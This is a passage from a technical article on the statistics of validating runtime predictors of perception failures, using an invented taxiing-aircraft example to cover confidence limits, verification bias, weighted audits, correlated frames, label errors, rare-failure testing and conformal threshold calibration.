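Splitting the confidence is simple but more conservative than necessary, because it allows for both probabilities being at their worst-case limits at once. Buehler's method treats the two counts together. It ranks all possible test results from best to worst, then finds the worst system that could still plausibly have produced a result at least as good as the actual one. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two components that must both work. One passed all six of its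 tests and the other passed all eight. At 90 per cent confidence, the lower limit on the reliability of the pair is 0.417 with splitting and 0.681 with Buehler's method.

Finding the worst plausible system is an optimisation problem, and a search that stops before it reaches the optimum overstates the reliability. In Li's example, a result of 0.7225 would look acceptable, but the confidence in it would be below the stated 90 per cent. An engineer who uses this method should ask for software that proves a bound on the optimum.

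### When engineers review only the alarms

So far, the engineers knew which of the 10,000 runs were failures. Now suppose they review only the 500 runs with alarms. They find 190 failures and 310 false alarms, so the predictor caught every failure they know of. The apparent miss rate is 0 in 190, but reviewing only runs with alarms would give a miss rate of zero for any predictor, however poor.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because doctors mostly verify a diagnosis in patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the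 scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9 per cent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan misses about 43 per cent of all cancers.

The remedy is to label some silent runs too, chosen at random. Say the engineers audit 2,000 of the 9,500 silent runs and find 2 failures. The failure rate among silent runs is then about 0.001, which suggests 9.5 failures in all 9,500. The estimates come out close to the true figures of the example:

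- joint probability: 9.5 / 10,000 = 0.00095
- miss rate: 9.5 / (190 + 9.5) = 4.8 per cent

For 2 failures in 2,000 audited silent runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.0031. Silent runs make up 95 per cent of all runs, so the upper limit on the joint probability is 0.0030. The 95 per cent is itself an estimate, so a cautious engineer leaves it out and claims 0.0031. Only a quarter of the runs needed labels, counting the 500 alarms, but the audit can't show that the joint probability is within the budget of 0.002. An audit of 6,000 silent runs that found failures at the same rate could show this, because its limit would be 0.00197.

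With so few failures, the estimated miss rate is sensitive to each one. It would have been 2.4 per cent if the audit had found one failure and 7.0 per cent if it had found three. Cronin and Vickers warn against trusting corrected estimates in this situation. They simulated screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10 per cent had a verified diagnosis, and computed a standard measure of the test's accuracy with 95 per cent intervals obtained by resampling the data. Only 77 per cent of the intervals contained the true value. Resampling cannot produce a kind of failure that the sample lacks, so the exact limit is safer here.

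Engineers must choose the silent runs to audit at random and label them as accurately as the runs with alarms. If they also look at silent runs in which a pilot complained, they should count these as a separate group and draw the random sample from the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* concludes that a test looks better than it is when doctors use a better reference test for its positive results than for its negative ones. The equivalent mistake here would be to check runs with alarms against the runway instruments but check silent runs by glancing at the video.

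### Auditing suspicious runs more heavily

Most silent runs are uneventful, so a random audit spends most of its labels on runs where nothing happened. Engineers can select suspicious runs more often, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compare several ways of doing this for neural networks. In the simplest, they sort the inputs into groups, estimate the failure rate in each group from a random sample, and weight each estimate by the size of the group:

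θ̂ = (1/N) Σ N_p θ̂_p

Here N is the total number of inputs, N_p is the number in group p, and θ̂_p is the share of failures in the sample from that group.

Suppose the engineers in the example rank the silent runs by how sharply the steering command jumped, and call the top 500 suspicious. Of the 10 undetected failures, 7 are in this group and 3 are among the other 9,000 runs. The engineers label all 500 suspicious runs and a random 1,500 of the others. Each failure found in the first group counts once, and each failure found in the second counts six times because the engineers label only one in six of those runs.

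If they find none of the three hidden failures, they estimate 7 undetected failures in total, and if they find one, they estimate 13. Over many audits they would get 10 on average, which is the true number, so the method is unbiased. The standard deviation of the estimate is 3.9 failures, compared with 6.1 for the random audit with the same 2,000 labels.

The upper limit doesn't improve, however. If the sample of 1,500 contains no failures, the suspicious runs contribute 0.0014 to the limit on the joint probability and the ordinary-looking runs contribute 0.0022, using a 97.5 per cent limit for each group. The total of 0.0036 is higher than the 0.0030 from the random audit. The ordinary-looking runs contribute most of it because the engineers sampled them more thinly to study the suspicious ones. Steering an audit towards suspicious runs is therefore a good way to find failures and estimate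 how many there are, but a safety limit still needs many labels among runs that look fine.

With 200 labels on images of handwritten digits, Guerriero and colleagues found about 70 errors when they selected images in proportion to the network's lack of confidence, against about 15 with random selection, and the accuracy estimates were similarly good. But one of their methods produced wild estimates whenever the sample included an error that the network had made with high confidence, because such an error had a small chance of selection and so received a very large weight. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem for language models, where reweighted estimates fell far below the true count if the sample missed a kind of failure, and far above it if a rare kind appeared once.

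This is a serious problem for failure predictors, because a silent failure is by definition one that the predictor rated as low risk. Ranking runs by the predictor's own score would give the worst failures the smallest chance of an audit. Signals that the predictor doesn't use, such as disagreement with GPS, are a better basis for ranking. Keeping part of the audit random also helps, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to stop any weight from growing too large. If the engineers draw 1,000 of their 2,000 labels at random from all 9,500 silent runs, every run has at least a 10.5 per cent chance of selection, so no failure can count as more than 9.5 failures.

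### Frames are not independent samples

Frames from the same failure are not independent evidence, so the Clopper–Pearson formula should be applied to runs rather than frames. A run of 100 seconds at ten frames per second contains 1,000 frames, so the campaign produced 10 million frames. Suppose each of the 10 undetected failures lasted 50 frames, which makes 500 bad frames. Applying the formula to frames counts these as 500 separate pieces of evidence instead of 10. It gives a limit 8 per cent above the estimate, equivalent to fewer than 11 undetected failures in 10,000 runs. The correct limit, calculated from runs, is 17.

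Survey statisticians have a rule for how much such a sample is worth. If each run has m frames and the correlation between frames of the same run is ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example ρ is only 0.049, but with 1,000 frames per run this reduces 10 million frames to the equivalent of about 200,000. The simplest solution is to count each run once, as an undetected failure or not. If a project has to report a rate per frame, it should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between runs.

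Salay and colleagues tested their perception safety case on frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. One category of scene had 67 frames and an error rate of 0.045, which corresponds to three errors. They added a margin of 0.065 for 99 per cent confidence and used an upper limit of 0.110. That margin matches a normal approximation that treats the frames as independent. The exact limit for three errors in 67 independent frames is 0.142, which would still be too low if several frames came from the same drive.

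Failures can also be correlated across whole runs, since several runs on one foggy morning can fail for the same reason. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster. Successive inputs may stay for a while in a region where the software fails, a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or the environment may become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

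Suppose the 10,000 runs took place over 100 days, with 100 runs a day, and all 10 undetected failures occurred on one day. The evidence is then one bad day in 100, which gives an upper limit of 4.7 per cent of days. If one run in 10 fails undetected on a bad day, as happened here, the limit on the joint probability is 0.0047, nearly three times the limit for independent runs. Without that assumption, the only firm limit is 0.047, because every run on a bad day might fail undetected. A report should therefore state how the failures were spread over days and places, and use days or sites as the unit if the failures cluster.

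### Errors in the labels

All of these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the labellers get 1 run in 1,000 wrong, which would be good for most labelling work. They would then report about nine or ten false failures among the 9,490 silent runs in which perception was sound, so all 10 counted failures could be labelling mistakes. Errors in the other direction could hide just as many real failures. When the label error rate equals the probability being estimated, the engineers cannot tell whether there were 0 undetected failures or 20.

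Rechecking the 10 reported failures takes little effort, and most teams will do it. But rechecking only those can lower the count and never raise it, which is verification bias again. The errors that matter for an upper limit are failures labelled as sound, and these are hidden among thousands of runs that nobody has a reason to revisit.

The safe correction is to add the rate of such errors to the limit, as Kläs and colleagues did for stop signs. If hidden failures make up at most 0.001 of all runs, the limit rises from 0.0017 to 0.0027. That rate is also unknown and must be estimated separately. Suppose a second team remeasures 5,000 randomly chosen runs with better instruments and finds one failure that the first team had labelled as sound. If each limit has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the sum is 0.00184 + 0.00111 = 0.00295. The system seemed to meet its budget of 0.002 but no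 longer does, and most of the increase comes from the allowance for labelling errors.

Public driving datasets give an idea of how common label errors can be. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 60 per cent in KITTI and by 40 per cent in COCO, a large general image collection, mainly because the original labels had left objects out. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found errors in 32 of 46 scenes in a driving dataset from Lyft. In another dataset, it found an unlabelled motorcycle close to the vehicle, which an internal audit had missed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians were still missing after careful validation. These are rates per object and don't translate directly into rates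 per run, but they are far higher than the 1 in 10,000 or lower that a limit of 0.002 would require.

For the taxiing aircraft, the label is a measured position, so it can contain measurement error. If the contract allows an error of 0.5 metres and the runway instruments are accurate to 0.1 metres, the engineers can count every measured error above 0.4 metres as a failure. Some sound runs will then count as failed, but no real failure will be missed because of measurement error.

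### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer given the figure of 0.0017 should first ask where the runs came from. Engineers must not have used them to train the network or the predictor, because both will do better on their training data. Guerriero and colleagues cite an experiment in which image classifiers lost 3 to 15 per cent of their accuracy on one benchmark, and 11 to 14 per cent on another, when researchers tested them on new images. Runs from the same afternoon and runway as the training data barely count as new, even if no frame appears in both sets.

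The tested software must also be the software that will be deployed. Retraining the network changes which runs fail, so the old miss rate may no longer apply even if the predictor is unchanged. The same is true of smaller changes, such as a new camera setting or a version of the network compressed to fit on the aircraft's computer. The reviewer can compare the version numbers or file hashes of the tested network, predictor and image processing with those in the release.

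Finally, the engineers must have fixed the alarm threshold before they counted. Suppose they notice that 3 of the 10 silent failures had scores just below the threshold, and lower it to catch them. The count drops to 7 and the formula gives a limit of 0.0013, but they have fitted the threshold to these failures, and the next 10,000 runs will contain different ones. They need new runs to test the new threshold. Alternatively, they can name five candidate thresholds in advance and calculate each limit at 99 per cent confidence, so that all five limits hold at once with 95 per cent confidence. The limit for 10 failures then rises from 0.0017 to 0.0020.

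## Validating the predictor when failures are rare

The 10,000 runs in the invented campaign contained 200 perception failures, enough to test the predictor reasonably well. If a better network failed only about once in 10,000 runs, the engineers would learn almost nothing about the predictor's miss rate from whether it caught that one failure.

### The rule of three

A predictor with miss rate m catches n independent failures in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose it has caught all n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of m at which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 0.05:

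(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, which leaves

m ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It approximates the Clopper–Pearson limit for a count of zero. After 100 failures without a miss, for example, the limit on the miss rate is about 3 per cent. The exact equation gives the numbers of failures in this table, and the numbers of runs are averages:

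| Miss rate to support | Failures needed, with no miss | Runs if perception fails once in 100 | Runs if perception fails once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 29.9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 299.5 million |

At 100 seconds per run, 29,900 runs take 35 days of continuous taxiing and 299.5 million take about 950 years.

Even a good predictor can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 0.5 per cent of failures, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 299 in a row. Engineers can plan a larger test that allows one or two misses. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 with one miss and 6.3 with two, so the test needs 473 or 628 failures, respectively, to support a limit of 1 per cent.

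Testing the predictor on naturally occurring failures takes as many runs as counting undetected failures directly. If perception fails in a share f of runs, collecting the 3/m failures takes 3/(f × m) runs. A direct count needs the same number of runs to support a joint probability of f × m. Testing the predictor separately therefore saves runs only if engineers can obtain failures faster than they occur in normal operation.

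### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before they used learned perception. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

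Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a life-critical system. If the system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs. A system that takes one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, as does a typical camera system. Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the software.

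Littlewood and Strigini ask what a failure-free test should lead an observer to expect if that observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so the chance of surviving another period as long as the test is one half. For the taxiing aircraft, 10,000 runs without an undetected failure would leave an even chance of at least one in the next 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through those 10,000 runs, the engineers would need 990,000 clean runs beforehand. An observer who already trusts the system can be more optimistic, but then the confidence comes mostly from the prior belief. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

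Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a further long period without failures before they can trust the repair. The same concern applies to retraining a network or a predictor.

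According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Dividing the claim between network and predictor reduces the number of runs needed, but it requires many failures on which to test the predictor. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ undetected failures per run. Counting undetected failures directly takes 300 million runs. Alternatively, engineers could show that perception fails in at most 1 run in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and that the predictor misses at most 1 failure in 1,000, which takes 2,995 failures without a miss. The combined confidence is then 90 per cent. A network that good fails so rarely that the engineers have to produce nearly all of the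 2,995 failures themselves, and the argument then depends on how well those failures represent the natural ones.

### What published counts support

Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor, FAME, missed 2 of 31 failures, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 19 per cent, about three times the observed rate. They calculated an exact interval for false alarms but none for the detection rate, although the detection rate comes from fewer than a third as many drives. They also counted only violations of the property that the monitor enforces, which concerns detection confidence, as failures. An error outside that property, such as a wrong distance to a correctly recognised pedestrian, would not count as a failure or a miss.

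Both misses were pedestrians whom the network had labelled as something else, and Yang and Wang respond with a new rule that it must never label a pedestrian as a statue. Applying this rule requires the object's true class, which is available in the simulator but not on the road, so the monitor would need another source of information, such as a second sensor. Rerunning the same drives and catching all 31 failures would not justify claiming a 9 per cent limit on the miss rate, because the rule was written to fit two of those failures.

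*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARQ, a network that judges whether a car's planned path is still safe when perception has missed another road user. The paper reports 8.5 per cent false negatives and 8.1 per cent false positives. Nobody can calculate a limit from these percentages without the number of failures. The upper limit would be about 12.5 per cent if the 8.5 per cent were 17 misses in 200, but about 8.8 per cent if it were 1,700 in 20,000.

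SPARQ's figure also covers only part of the detection task. Another monitor gives the network the position of the missed road user, and the experiments assume that this monitor has already detected the error. If it missed 10 per cent of the errors, the two together would miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.085, or about 18 per cent.

Two papers report tests on physical robots. They count failed task attempts rather than perception errors, but the same statistics apply. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based monitor in 40 trials of a two-armed robot packing reels and 40 simulated trials of a robot sorting tools. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that read the internal activity of the network controlling a robot, and tests them on a task with a stove.

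| Test | Failures | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang, simulated drives | 31 | 2 | 6% | 19% |
| Ajith and colleagues, simulated tool sorting | 12 | 1 | 8% | 34% |
| Ajith and colleagues, real reel packing | 18 | 3 | 17% | 38% |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures*, real stove task | 11 | 3 | 27% | 56% |

None of these tests could support the 10 per cent miss rate used in the budget for the taxiing aircraft. The limits in the table overlap too much to rank the monitors. The table also does not show how much worse a monitor does on a real robot than in simulation, because Ajith and colleagues used different tasks for the two settings.

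An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to act. On the stove task, the alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. If the fallback had needed three seconds, at least half of the alarms would have been too late and would have counted as additional misses.

Failures are scarce, and any used to train the predictor are unavailable for validating it. When Ajith and colleagues increased the number of labelled training episodes from 52 to 100, their monitor's average precision at detecting failures rose from 46 to 72 per cent.

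### The right denominator

A large test set does not help if it contains few failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) therefore scores its detectors by the share of true failures they flag. Accuracy would be misleading because, if perception fails once in 100 runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate.

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, tested a lidar-based monitor that looks for objects a car's main detector has overlooked. The monitor missed 4 of 3,046 relevant objects, or 0.13 per cent. But a miss by the monitor leads to an undetected failure only if the detector has also missed the object. At its most sensitive setting, the detector missed 18 objects. The paper doesn't state how many of these the monitor also missed, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the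 monitor's miss rate for those objects is therefore between 15 and 44 per cent.

At a less sensitive setting, the detector missed 90 objects, and the limit for the same monitor fell to between 3 and 10 per cent, although the monitor hadn't improved. The detector was now also missing prominent objects, which the monitor found easily, whereas most of its misses at the sensitive settings were occluded objects. All 4 objects the monitor missed were heavily occluded. Improving a network can therefore raise the predictor's miss rate, because the remaining failures are the difficult ones.

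### Collecting failures where they are common

Engineers can save many runs by testing in conditions where perception often fails and then weighting the results by how common those conditions are. If condition k makes up a share w_k of runs, perception fails in a share f_k of those runs and the predictor misses a share m_k of those failures, then

P(failed and silent) = Σ w_k f_k m_k.

Suppose the sun is low in 2 per cent of taxi runs, and perception fails in 1 in 10 of these and 1 in 10,000 of the others. Collecting 299 failures would take about 142,500 runs in ordinary operation, but only about 2,990 in low sun. If the predictor catches all 299 failures in low sun, its miss rate in those conditions is at most 1 per cent.

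This does not support a limit of 1 per cent overall, because the engineers have no failures from the other 98 per cent of runs. The safe assumption is that the predictor misses every failure there. With the other rates taken as known, the limit on the joint probability becomes

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.00002 + 0.000098 = 0.000118.

Dividing by the overall failure rate of 0.0021 gives an upper limit of 5.6 per cent on the miss rate. Most of this limit now comes from ordinary conditions, where fewer than one in 20 of the failures occur, so further testing in low sun would hardly lower it. To show a limit of even 10 per cent for ordinary conditions alone, the engineers would need 29 failures there, or about 290,000 runs.

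The team needs separate evidence for the weights, such as weather records for the route and season, and should spread its low-sun runs over several airports and weeks.

### Simulation with importance sampling

A simulator can produce rare conditions on demand. In importance sampling, engineers draw each simulated run x from a distribution g that favours difficult conditions, and then correct for the distortion. If p(x) is the probability of the run in real operation, the estimate of the joint probability from n runs is

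P̂ = (1/n) Σ U(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where U is 1 if perception failed and the predictor was silent, and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/g is the weight of the run. The estimate is right on average because g cancels, as long as g gives some probability to every run in which an undetected failure could occur. The same sum over all perception failures estimates the failure rate, and dividing the first estimate by the second gives the miss rate.

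Suppose dense fog occurs in 1 real run out of 1,000, and the engineers simulate 500 runs in fog and 500 in clear air. A foggy run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a clear run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If they find 50 undetected failures in fog and none in clear air, the estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

Without importance sampling, they would have needed 10,000 runs on average to see a single undetected failure.

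The standard error, about 14 per cent of the estimate, understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the failures in the sample. If one of the clear runs had also ended in an undetected failure, it would have added 1.998/1,000 and raised the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021, or 21-fold. With no undetected failures in 500 clear runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.006, which is 60 times the estimate.

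Weights become more extreme as engineers vary more conditions at once. If ten independent conditions, such as rain, a dirty lens or a worn centreline, each occur in 10 per cent of real runs and half of simulated runs, a run with none of them has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357. Such runs make up 35 per cent of real operation but only 1 in 1,024 simulated runs. A campaign of 1,000 simulated runs would include about one, and the whole estimate could depend on its outcome.

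As in the audits of silent runs, drawing a tenth of the runs from the real distribution caps the weights, here at 10. A report should also state the largest weights and calculate a separate limit for the ordinary conditions, where a single failure counts most.

### Searches and synthetic corruptions

Engineers can also search the simulator for failures, for example by adjusting the aircraft's starting position and the light until perception fails and the predictor doesn't flag the failure. In a similar search, the flight-simulator study by Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal found starting positions from which the aircraft left the runway. A search can disprove a claim that the predictor catches every failure, and it can reveal a cause of failure that nobody had considered.

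A search for failures can't estimate a miss rate, because it chooses cases by how badly they turn out. Fifty undetected failures might all come from a single combination of runway patch and sun angle that no aircraft will meet in a year, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the conditions where failures occur. Littlewood and Strigini take the same view of stress tests for software, which they consider at best a debugging aid. The results can still guide measurement. If searches keep leading to low-sun conditions, engineers can include more low-sun runs in an importance sample and use its weights to correct for the oversampling.

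Synthetic corruptions are even easier to produce. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They applied fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths, to 2,212 synthetic images, which produced 33,180 corrupted images. The dataset also contains real footage, but they left it out because they had trained the network only on synthetic images.

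The 33,180 images show only 79 runways. Dario and colleagues consider images of the same runway too similar to split between training and validation data. That similarity also limits what the test set can prove. If a monitor had no undetected failure on any of the 79 runways, the upper limit on the share of runways with such a failure would be 3.7 per cent. Engineers who treated every corrupted image as independent would claim a limit of 0.009 per cent.

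The kind of corruption can also favour a particular monitor. One monitor that Dario and colleagues tested measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It raises an alarm when any of these is unusual for the training data. Brightening an image changes one of these properties directly, and noise can change others. But an image in which the network mistakes a road for the runway may be normal in all four. The monitor could therefore have a low miss rate on corrupted images even if it missed most such failures.

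SPARQ's simulated failures raise a similar doubt, because real detectors do not miss road users at random. Its designers simulated most perception errors by deleting a randomly chosen road user near a random position in a recorded scene. Buerkle and colleagues found that, at sensitive settings, most of the objects their detector missed were occluded, and a monitor may find such misses harder to detect than randomly chosen ones. Corruptions and deletions are useful for comparing versions of a predictor and finding its faults, but engineers can use them to estimate its miss rate for natural failures only if they can show that artificial and natural failures affect the predictor in the same way.

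### From simulated failures to real ones

An argument from simulation has to deal with two differences. The simulator may produce the wrong mix of failures, and the predictor may react differently to a simulated failure than to the same failure in reality. Imagine that engineers could rebuild every real failure in the simulator. If the predictor is silent in reality, then either it is also silent on the rebuilt version or the two versions disagree. This gives

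m_real ≤ c × m_sim + d.

Here m_sim is the miss rate on simulated failures. The factor c is the largest ratio, across all kinds of failure, of frequency in reality to frequency in the simulator. The term d is the share of real failures for which the predictor raises no alarm in reality but raises one in the simulator.

Suppose the predictor catches all of 2,995 simulated failures, so m_sim is at most 0.001, and the engineers can justify setting c to 5. They then rebuild 60 real failures in the simulator, and the predictor raises an alarm for both the real and simulated versions of each. By the rule of three, d is at most 0.049. The real miss rate is therefore at most 5 × 0.001 + 0.049, or 5.4 per cent.

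But the predictor caught all 60 real failures, which gives a limit of 4.9 per cent without any simulation, so the 2,995 simulated failures have added nothing. The same problem would arise with other numbers, because d can only be measured on real failures, and a small sample of them leaves a large limit on d. A comparison between simulation and reality therefore cannot by itself support a much lower miss rate than the real failures alone could.

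To improve on counting, engineers need another reason to believe that d is small, and the predictor's design can provide one. A predictor that only compares the network's position estimate with GPS does not use the image, so it does not matter whether simulated fog looks real. Engineers can test it on thousands of wrong estimates paired with recorded GPS data, and they only have to defend the choice of wrong estimates and the range of GPS errors. This does not work for a predictor that reads the camera image, because any flaw in the rendering might trigger the alarm.

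Engineers can also check whether simulated failures are easier to detect than real ones. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* calculates, for each signal its detector uses, the gap between the averages for successful and failed episodes, relative to their spread. Engineers can apply the same calculation to real and simulated failures. If a signal separates the simulated failures from normal runs much more clearly than it separates the real ones, m_sim is probably too low. A close match is encouraging but does not prove that d is small, because two sets of failures can have the same average and still differ in the rare cases that the predictor misses.

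A stronger test is to use simulation alone to forecast how well the predictor will perform at a new airport, and then measure its performance there. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the simulated limits held at eight airports, the probability that they hold at a ninth is 9/10, provided the ninth resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no accepted way to measure such resemblance for software, and that engineers cannot yet use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. A 10 per cent chance that the limits fail at the new airport is also far too large for an argument about a miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

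### Failure types that no dataset contains

Unlike every method that produces failures on purpose, tests in ordinary operation include causes that nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often those causes occur. A simulator contains only what its designers put in. If a kind of failure occurs in reality but never in the simulator, c in the formula above becomes infinite and the limit is useless.

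Engineers can use a sample of natural failures to estimate what share of future failures will have a new cause. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of causes that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the total number of failures. If engineers sort 300 natural failures by cause and six causes appear only once, then about 6 in 300, or 2 per cent, of future failures will have a cause that is not in the sample. Nobody knows whether the predictor would catch these failures. If it missed them all, they would add about 2 percentage points to the miss rate, so no number of simulated failures with known causes could support a limit of 0.1 per cent on that rate.

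The estimate assumes that future failures come from the same conditions as the sample, so it doesn't account for anything that did not exist during the campaign, such as a new style of runway marking or a ground vehicle with an unfamiliar shape. Yang and Wang concede that their monitor offers no protection in situations that none of its rules cover, and a learned predictor has no measured miss rate for a cause that appears in neither its training nor its test data. Engineers can restrict where the aircraft operates and watch for changes there. The probability that something new appears anyway belongs in the term for runs outside the intended conditions, and engineers have to estimate its value by judgement because no test has sampled it.

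## Setting the alarm threshold so that the miss rate is bounded

The tests described so far use a fixed alarm threshold and measure how many failures the predictor misses. In conformal calibration, engineers instead choose an acceptable miss rate, then use the predictor's scores on past failures to find a threshold that achieves it. The bound on misses holds for any score, but a poor score leads to more false alarms.

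### Ranking past failures

Suppose the engineers have 99 taxi runs in which perception failed. For each run, they record the predictor's score at the moment perception first failed. The failures with the lowest scores looked most like normal operation. The engineers set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. The predictor would have missed the four failures with lower scores.

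When perception fails in a new run under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The predictor misses the failure only if the new score is below the fifth-lowest old one, which puts it in one of the five lowest places. The probability of a miss is therefore 5 in 100. For a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores,

P(silent | failed) ≤ k / (n + 1),

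with equality if no two scores are the same.

The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old failures and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. It fails if the old failures come from winter and the new one from summer. It also fails if the engineers trained the predictor on the 99 failures, because the predictor would then score them higher than new ones.

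A target miss rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 failures, which is 19 for 5 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 499 for 0.2 per cent. With fewer, even a threshold set at the lowest score is too high. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this method for driver warnings and robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They prove that, with too few failures, no rule based on such rankings can have a false alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of failures. With 49 failures and a target of 1 per cent, for example, the predictor must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations. Setting the threshold at the lowest of the 49 scores gives a miss rate of 2 per cent, and the only way to halve it is to add alarms at random half of the time.

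Luo and colleagues state their bound as ε + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of failures. The second term allows for rounding, because the threshold must fall at a whole rank. With 99 failures and ε set to 0.05, their bound is 6 per cent, although their algorithm achieves 5 per cent. To keep false alarms low, they recommend about 1.5 times the minimum number of failures, or about 30 for a target of 5 per cent. In many of their tests, fewer than 1 per cent of safe situations triggered a warning.

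### What one calibration set can promise

The 5 per cent is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with 99 new failures and a new threshold. Engineers calibrate only once, so if their 99 failures happen to include few difficult ones, the threshold will be too high and the miss rate will exceed 5 per cent for as long as they use that threshold.

The miss rate that a single calibration actually achieves has a known distribution. If there are no ties, it is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) derives the equivalent result from much older work on tolerance regions, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it holds for any score because the method uses only ranks. For 99 failures, the distribution gives these figures:

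| Threshold set at | Average miss rate | Chance that the actual miss rate is above that average | 95% upper limit on the actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1% | 37% | 3.0% |
| Second-lowest | 2% | 41% | 4.7% |
| Fifth-lowest | 5% | 44% | 9.0% |

The limits in the last column are the Clopper–Pearson limits for 0, 1 and 4 misses in 99 failures. Engineers can therefore use the same failures to set the threshold and to bound its miss rate, as long as they choose the rank before looking at the scores.

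In a stricter version of the method, engineers choose the highest rank whose 95 per cent confidence limit on the miss rate is within the target. With 99 failures and a target of 5 per cent, they set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, which will cause more false alarms. Bounding the miss rate at 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires 299 failures with the threshold at the lowest score, the same number as the rule of three. Conformal calibration needs only 99 failures for a 1 per cent target because its guarantee is weaker.

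Luo and colleagues base the stronger guarantee on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. This would require about 15,000 failures for the same 1 per cent limit. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a bound of this type for conformal methods. The exact Beta calculation is just as general here and needs a fiftieth of the data.

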